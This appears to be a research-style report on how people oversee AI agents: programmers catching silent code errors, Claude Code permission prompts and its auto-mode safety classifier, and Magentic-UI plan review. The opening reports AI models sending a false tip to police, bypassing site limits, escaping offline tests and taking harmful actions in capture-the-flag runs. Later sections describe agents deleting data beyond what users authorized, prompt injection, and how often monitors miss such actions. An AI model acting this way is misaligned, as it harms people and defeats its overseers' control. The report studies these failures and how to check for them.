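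Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police objected to the tip and also complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months. In its statement, the department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

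Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. After the break-ins, Anthropic had already introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes the edges of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and had set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards.

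Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, and this time they were right, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would act on a real network.

Cutting off the internet is the most direct change, since an agent with no connection cannot send a form to the police. It does not cover Claude's ordinary work inside the company, where some of the October cases arose. It also depends on someone checking that the connection is closed, because the tests that led to the four break-ins were supposed to be offline too.

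## Errors that pass the tests: an experiment with 36 programmers

The people who supervised Anthropic's security tests had the same false information as the agents. Most users are better placed, because they know what they asked for and can check the result against it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this when nothing signals a problem. In the experiment, 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The study examined 71 cases in which the code was wrong but passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed the error in 28 of these cases (39%), although they could reread the full requirements at any time.

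### How the experiment worked

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, such as building class attendance lists from check-in scans. The agent wrote its code directly into the participant's file. The participant then ran a set of checks without seeing what they contained, and could hand in the code only after it passed them. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

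In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or trying suitable examples. Participants did one task of each kind, saw the results, and then did three more. One of the 72 silent-error cases has no recorded outcome, which leaves 71.

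Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the researchers measured with ratings after each task. Behavioral oversight is what people visibly do to check, such as running the code on examples of their own. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the error. A company's logs of approvals and test runs record only behavioral oversight.

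### Checking something and checking the right thing

The researchers followed each silent error through the steps a participant had to take to fix it:

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent error | 71 | |
| The participant made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 6 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 25 |
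| A check produced evidence of the error | 35 | 5 |
| The participant recognized the error | 30 | 5 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly, which left 43 missed errors. In 23 of these, by far the largest group, the participant checked the work only in a generic way, for example by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its solution. Very few people skipped checking altogether, and most of those who looked at a relevant risk fixed the error.

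In the billing task, the agent had to add up what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it instead of subtracting it. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
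| An approved charge of $50 and a canceled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The second test is sensible, since the requirements mention cancellations, but the code handles those correctly. Only the third test exposes the error. The person running it also has to know that the balance should be zero, because the program reports $50 without a warning. In five of the 71 cases, participants had evidence like this on the screen and did not realize what it meant.

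Many participants relied on tests they had not chosen themselves. One assumed the solution was correct once the supplied checks and test cases had passed, a habit that Dhanorkar and colleagues also found among professional developers. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them, which can work, but only if the person knows what the tests leave out. A third participant, however, noticed that the supplied example for one task never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that case should not matter. The participant tried mixed-case input, and the code failed.

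Mistakes can be hard to recognize even in a single line of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers small functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result and raise an error if it is not. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from tossing a coin.

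One function in that study lists the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return a single 1. A faulty assertion required two 1s, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the mistake. Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. People were more confident with an explanation that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with no explanation. These results are a problem for proposals to have developers review short assertions or tests instead of long programs. Developers would have less to read, but a reviewer who cannot tell a wrong assertion from a right one will approve a test that lets the error through.

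Writing detailed requirements beforehand may help people check the right things. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 72 people wrote a program with ChatGPT-4o, an older model, added at least five tests of their own and confirmed that the code passed them. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests. When people had started straight away, their programs failed an average of 21.5 of these, and they overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points. Filling in a short template for goals, inputs and constraints first barely reduced the average, to 19.7. The average was 11.4 in a third group, who also had to write down what must always hold, what must never happen, the unusual cases and how to break ties.

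The third group underestimated its pass rate by 22 points, about as far off as the first group but in the opposite direction. Underestimating is probably safer, because people who doubt their code have a reason to test it again. The failure counts also need some caution. Unlike in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where the requirements were available to read, the hidden tests here included plausible rules that the task description never stated, so some of the failures were wrong guesses about what the researchers had in mind.

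### Confidence, time and skill

Participants who missed a silent error were usually sure of their work. In 34 of 43 such cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 on all six tasks, while the share of errors fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. The programmers' confidence was therefore almost useless for judging whether the code was ready.

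Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been slightly more useful. The average rating was 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the error and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught only one of their two silent errors, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. But the ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than people who gave themselves lower ratings.

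Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing the code must account for some of the difference, but it can't account for all of it, because Kaufman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study that involved no repairs. Their programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake, since finding a flaw takes more work than accepting something plausible.

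Participants did not always find more errors when they spent more time. They averaged 8.7 minutes on a timetable task, where only one of 12 found the error, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine of 12 did.

The researchers also looked for physical signs of careful checking. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither reliably distinguished the errors they fixed from those they missed. Pauses in typing were a better sign. On tasks where participants fixed the error, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they did not fix it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so software that measures attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could wrongly classify a careful reviewer as idle.

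Programmers with more skill fixed more of their silent errors. The six beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced ones 57.1%. These groups are small (the advanced programmers fixed eight of their 14 silent errors), and people rated their own skill. How often people delegated long tasks to AI made no measurable difference, which suggests that knowing how to use an agent is a different ability from knowing whether its code is right. If so, long reliance on agents could weaken oversight by eroding people's ability to judge code.

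Other evidence on skill is mixed. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or Python expertise made people better at judging assertions. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about programming with AI. Respondents with more years of experience reported reading AI-written code more carefully, but the correlation was modest (0.27), and careful readers can still miss errors.

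### Improvement in the second round

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did not check more often. In both rounds, they made some extra check in about 91% of cases. The difference appeared further along:

| Stage | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Some extra check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| A check relevant to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
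| Evidence of the error | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognized the error | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the error, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Participants improved most clearly at interpreting the evidence. When a check had exposed the error, they recognized it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increases in errors recognized and errors fixed are statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and errors exposed could be due to chance.

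Between the rounds, participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. One who had expected to do well on all three but failed one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully afterwards. This is encouraging, because the feedback took little effort to provide and the participants received no training in how to test. However, every participant got the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of practice on the first three tasks. Suspecting a trap is also natural in a laboratory study, and a programmer at work may not stay suspicious for long.

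Average confidence on the silent-error tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. The gap between confidence and results narrowed because the results improved.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected that an obvious failure would make people more careful with the agent's next work. When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%). This may be because a failure makes people more careful and a single success is enough to relax them again.

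The researchers call this evidence suggestive, with good reason. The 11 cases with a task in between came from only six people. Some tasks were also much harder than others, and different tasks tended to fall at different points in the sequence. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's difficulty, but that adjustment is rough because it is based on about a dozen attempts per task.

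Overall, silent errors were no easier to catch after a visible failure. Participants fixed about 39% of those that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The comparison is imperfect because each person had the same order of conditions in both rounds, so half of the "before" cases came in the second round, after the person had already seen a visible failure in the first.

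The 39% rate also makes the fading explanation less convincing. If a failure raised people's attention only for a while, they should have gone back to catching roughly 39% of errors, but they caught only 9%. The correct task may have falsely reassured them, the six people may have been weaker programmers, or the result may be largely chance. An experiment that varied only the gap between the failure and the next error could settle this.

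### Reliable automation and complacency

Researchers studied the effect of reliability on attention long before AI agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, and switched between a low and a high share every ten minutes for others.

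After about 20 minutes, people whose system performed consistently were substantially worse at noticing its failures. This was early experimental evidence that steady performance makes a system harder to oversee, an idea Passi and Singh apply to agents. It also makes it more plausible that visible failures have a lasting effect, since the people who did better had a system that repeatedly got worse, although a single failed check is a much weaker reminder than that.

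The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment described something similar. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or little was at stake. Much of this reduced checking was deliberate, and often reasonable, because checking everything would cancel out the time the AI saved. One interviewee called the lack of checking a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

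But people did not always notice that they had stopped checking. One person said they might not realize it when very busy. Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A long exchange with the AI also did not mean that the user was evaluating its work, since a user can keep replying "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this" while looking only at the final result.

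Complacency explains only part of the programming experiment's results. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task in the flight simulation, however reliable the system was. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also ties complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The programmers had one task at a time and still missed most of the silent errors. Their agent was also unreliable, with a wrong first attempt in four of the six tasks. However, they may already have trusted such agents from everyday use.

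More likely, attention alone was not enough. Someone watching the simulated aircraft could apparently see a malfunction by looking for it, but the billing error shows up only when someone thinks to enter a refund or works through the code that handles one. A reminder to pay attention might help in the six cases where people made no extra check. In the 23 cases with only generic checks, participants also needed an idea of what could go wrong, which an interface could try to supply.

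### How far the results apply

The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted:

| Task | Silent error | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Class conflicts | Treats back-to-back classes as overlapping | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
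| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Tags | Lists "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

The rate would have been near 8% if all six errors had been like the first, and near 75% if all six had been like the last. The researchers had not noticed such large differences in their pilot tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people miss errors, and of how little their confidence reflects those misses, than of how many errors people miss in general.

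The conditions also differed from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Each task involved a single function, which a participant could read in full, whereas a change to a large project may touch many files. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the outcome had mattered. Professional teams may also have a second person review the code.

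The errors in the experiment were artificial, but current agents also leave undetected errors in their code. In *FeatureArc*, the benchmark of features built in stages, agents passed the hidden tests for the first stage in 62.7% of attempts, but the finished feature worked as a whole in only 28.5%. Agents delivered the next stage's new functions in 70.2% of cases after a successful stage, but in only 22.6% after a failed one. The agents' own tests rarely rechecked earlier stages, so a person who relied on those tests would have had little chance of finding the original fault.

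Programmers also report such errors in their own work. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99.1% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The first figure doesn't measure how often this happens per task, and respondents could count only the bugs that were eventually found.

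## Asking a person to approve each action: permission prompts in Claude Code

The 36 programmers in that experiment judged code the agent had already written, whereas a permission prompt comes before the agent acts. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can read files freely but needs the user's approval for most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. When the user refuses a bad action, the detection delay is zero and there is nothing to undo.

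This works only if people read the prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of them, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%. Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful person would approve too, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex because of approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention.

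Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

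Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its permission prompts with the same care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

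### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283 it has been the built-in default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which auto mode checks an action. The user's own rules come first, so a user can block a command or require a prompt for it. But auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. Next, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, except for a few protected ones such as its own settings. Most other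 actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive one could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the results mainly because they can include hostile instructions from a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection.

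This protection also withholds information the classifier could use. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. In a few cases, Claude Code supplies the missing information. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

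The classifier decides in two stages. A quick filter first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through the case. It has more than twenty default rules on what to block, including deleting data irreversibly, sending private data outside, disabling security logs and deploying software to a live service. It also judges whether the user authorized the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a project), the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

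A user can add limits in conversation. If the user says "don't push", the classifier should stop the agent from uploading code, even though it would normally allow this. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A rule in the settings is safer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Auto mode restarts when the user approves the prompted action. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled job, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

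### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The quick filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 actions. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the 17% represents only nine missed cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

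In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without authorizing it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

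### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August, Anthropic published evidence about how carefully people review actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

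People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. To separate the two explanations, the vendor would have to place the dangerous command at a random point in each session and compare testers whose sessions ran equally long.

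Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked six that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), which is 76 percentage points more than a person alone but only 0.6 points more than the classifier alone. Gaining that 0.6 points would require someone to answer every prompt.

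This small gain would have been larger if the person and the classifier had missed commands independently. In that case, 9.5% of commands (86.4% × 11.0%) would have got past both, and together they would have stopped about 90.5%. The person would have caught about 16 of the commands that the classifier missed, instead of six. People stopped only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it also stopped. One possible reason is that some commands had fewer obvious signs of danger.

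The calculation assumes that people would be as attentive with a classifier as without one. They might pay less attention if they knew it had already checked the action, or more if they saw only a few doubtful cases. A person who caught half of the 116 commands the classifier allowed would raise the total to 94.5%, so the experiment shows only that inattentive approval adds little.

A person and a classifier can also miss the same errors because both judge the text of a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Reading the prompt more carefully would do little to help a person catch this unless they also opened that file. The researchers built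 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Between 35.3% and 94.1% of the tasks ended in harm under six existing approval systems, including auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier. The rate was 7.8% under a system that first ran each command in a sealed environment and examined the effects.

### How much the company's figures show

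Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. It says auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code submissions. This conflict of interest doesn't make the results wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small flaws in the design to explain. But the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where approving a bad command did them no harm. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

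The experiment also measures only how often dangerous commands were approved. A check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 of them, so a full comparison of people with the classifier would also require data on how often each refused harmless commands in the same sessions. Anthropic reports results only for the dangerous commands.

Anthropic looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

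These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. By these percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would have done slightly worse. These counts are invented, and the real ones may show that auto mode did better, but we can't compare the modes without them. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work.

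Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also got better at catching attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions and never succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with all the checks off.

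### A harmless action can still be the wrong one

All these tests ask whether a check stops dangerous actions. Whether an action is what the user wanted is a separate matter, as some of the earlier examples show:

| | The user wants it | The user does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Deleting old branches that the user named | Deleting shared branches when the user meant local copies |
| Harmless | Adding page buttons to a long list | Building infinite scroll when the user meant page buttons |

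Auto mode is designed to stop actions like deleting the shared branches. Its classifier treats the user's wishes mainly as permission, which can make a risky action acceptable. The infinite scroll breaks no rule and endangers nothing, so the classifier has no grounds to block it. That change would never reach the classifier anyway, because the agent can make it entirely by editing files in the project folder. Anthropic lets such edits through because users can inspect them later using version control. Catching the misreading therefore depends on the kind of after-the-fact review that often failed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

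*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also notes that under permission systems in general, an agent can stay within its permissions while exceeding the scope of its task.

Auto mode does worse as the right decision depends more on what the user meant:

| Actions the classifier should have stopped | Share it stopped |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 94.3% |
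| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89.0% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorized | 83% |
| 24 actions outside limits the user had mostly left unstated | 46% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, and two of the samples are small, so only the general pattern is informative. The last row comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code and two competing products on 128 routine operations tasks. The requests were deliberately incomplete, such as one to delete old files that didn't say whose. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 actions outside the intended scope (46%), but also 19 of 52 within it (37%), so it hardly distinguished the two. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request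 nor in anything the agent had read, so no approver could have known those rules without asking.

The researchers then added one sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project in the test environment. When Claude Code's classifier judged the same actions again, it missed 16 of 24 without the sentence and two with it. (It had missed 13 the first time, so its decisions vary between runs.) The sentence also reduced the share of permitted actions it blocked from 42% to 2%. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These sentences were complete and correct because the researchers wrote them from the answer key, but real users would leave things out.

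A checker that considers both danger and the user's wishes can also give more weight to danger. OpenAI's Codex rates how well the user authorized an action and how much harm it could do. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky. In explaining nearly all of these approvals, it described the action as small, contained or reversible. This is reasonable if the only purpose is to prevent serious harm, but it doesn't help a user whose files the agent should have left alone.

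A manual prompt gives the user a chance to notice that the agent has misread the request. A user who sees an edit that adds infinite scroll, for example, can refuse it because it is the wrong feature. Developers seem to watch for these mistakes. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changes more than they asked. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Auto mode takes over the decisions about danger, but it also removes many of the pauses in which a user might have noticed a misunderstanding or an unrequested change.

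According to the documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it. In the survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The HiL-Bench results suggest that coding agents already ask too rarely, so auto mode makes early misreadings more likely to go uncorrected until the work is finished.

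### Why users reject more plans than actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan describes the whole approach in words users can compare with what they had in mind, while they may not be able to tell the goal from a single command.

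But the 39% does not show that people catch misreadings. To reject a plan, the user chooses to keep planning and tells the agent what to change. They may do so because the agent misunderstood the request, or because they want more detail, have a better idea or have changed their mind. People who ask for a plan are also likely to want to discuss it. The figure also leaves out misreadings in plans that users approved. Suppose that 30 of 100 plans contain a misreading, and that users reject 39 plans, ten of which contain one. The other 20 misread plans go ahead. The 3% is just as hard to interpret, because it might be the right share to reject if almost all the requests are fine.

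### Whether approving actions wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge their safety and keep track of a plan, all at once and faster than anyone can read, so people decide quickly and out of habit. Over months, they also lose practice at the work they have delegated, as Bainbridge warned industrial operators would.

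Mitchell and her coauthors add that training could make the problem worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, agents will learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training would then reinforce the conditions that made the users careless. They present this as a risk, not something they have observed, but it is a good reason to be wary of approval as a measure of quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* supports this caution, since it found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

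The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits with the idea that approving actions tires people within a session. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other automation and of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. These studies don't show how months of approving an agent's actions affect a programmer. Passi coauthored the paper, so it is not independent support for the Data & Society primer or the developer interviews.

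One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and her coauthors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired user may not read them and a wrong explanation can create false trust. These replies are reasonable, but people may still learn where to direct their attention. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues found more errors after seeing one round of results.

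The paper proposes six groups of remedies, and auto mode provides only some of what they call for:

| Remedy | Example | What auto mode does |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | Removes friction |
| Better choice of decisions | Automated checks, and review of related changes together | Checks actions automatically and leaves more of the work for review at the end |
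| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors that show whether people are still paying attention | Nothing comparable in daily use |
| Training | Regular practice without AI | Nothing |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Reduces the number of prompts |
| Roles | Reviewers who gain nothing from approving | Separates the classifier from the agent, but the user still reviews their own project |

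Auto mode is a good answer to approval fatigue because it takes over the repetitive decisions that people handle worst. But Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that require no judgment. Deciding whether "clean up the PR" permits an agent to overwrite a project's history requires judgment, and most of the misses Anthropic examined involved decisions of this kind.

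Some of the other remedies also have drawbacks. Planting errors and timing reviews amounts to workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. People may also dislike the extra steps that keep them alert. Still, planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer is reading, and Anthropic's vendor used the same method on its testers. A company could plant harmless errors for its own developers to see how they respond when the files are theirs.

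Auto mode may also leave people poorly prepared for the decisions it returns to them. After three blocks in a row, the user has to judge an action that is part of work they did not do, in a session they may not have looked at for hours. These prompts should be rare enough that people read them, an advantage over Manual mode. But the user also needs to know what the agent was trying to achieve, and since version 2.1.208, the notice for a block has usually read only "Blocked by classifier".

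## Showing users the plan and the agent's assumptions: three studies of Magentic-UI

A user who returns to an agent's work after an hour has to find out what it did before judging whether the result is right. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that Microsoft introduced in 2025, is a web-browsing agent that extends the older Magentic-One system. It gives users unusually full information about its work by showing its plan before it starts and recording every step. In three small studies, people who were shown much of this information still missed many of the agent's errors.

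### How the user takes part

According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, a lead agent called the Orchestrator turns the user's request into a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite, add or delete steps, or ask for changes in the chat, and work begins only when the user accepts the plan. The Orchestrator then gives each step to the user or to one of several specialized agents, which browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. The user can pause the agents at any time, take over the browser and hand it back. If the plan won't work, for example because a website is down, the Orchestrator asks the user's permission to follow a new one.

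Magentic-UI also uses permission prompts, but only for some actions. As Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action by whether the user could undo it. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt, and scrolling never does. The effect of a click varies, so a separate AI model decides whether it needs approval.

The main argument for reviewing a plan is that a run can last from minutes to hours, so correcting a misunderstanding beforehand wastes less time. A plan can also remind users of things they would not have thought to mention. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. Searching Amazon is a reasonable plan, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can change that step. People seem willing to object at this point, since Claude Code users reject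 plans far more often than individual actions.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much human help improves Magentic-UI's accuracy on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with an AI model simulating the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% when the simulated user could consult a human-written plan for solving each question. This is weak evidence about plan review by ordinary users, who rarely have a working solution to consult. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

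### The first study: small errors that changed the result

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what real users notice. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

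| Task | Wrong results | An error that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The record listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to some of the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a ticket price |

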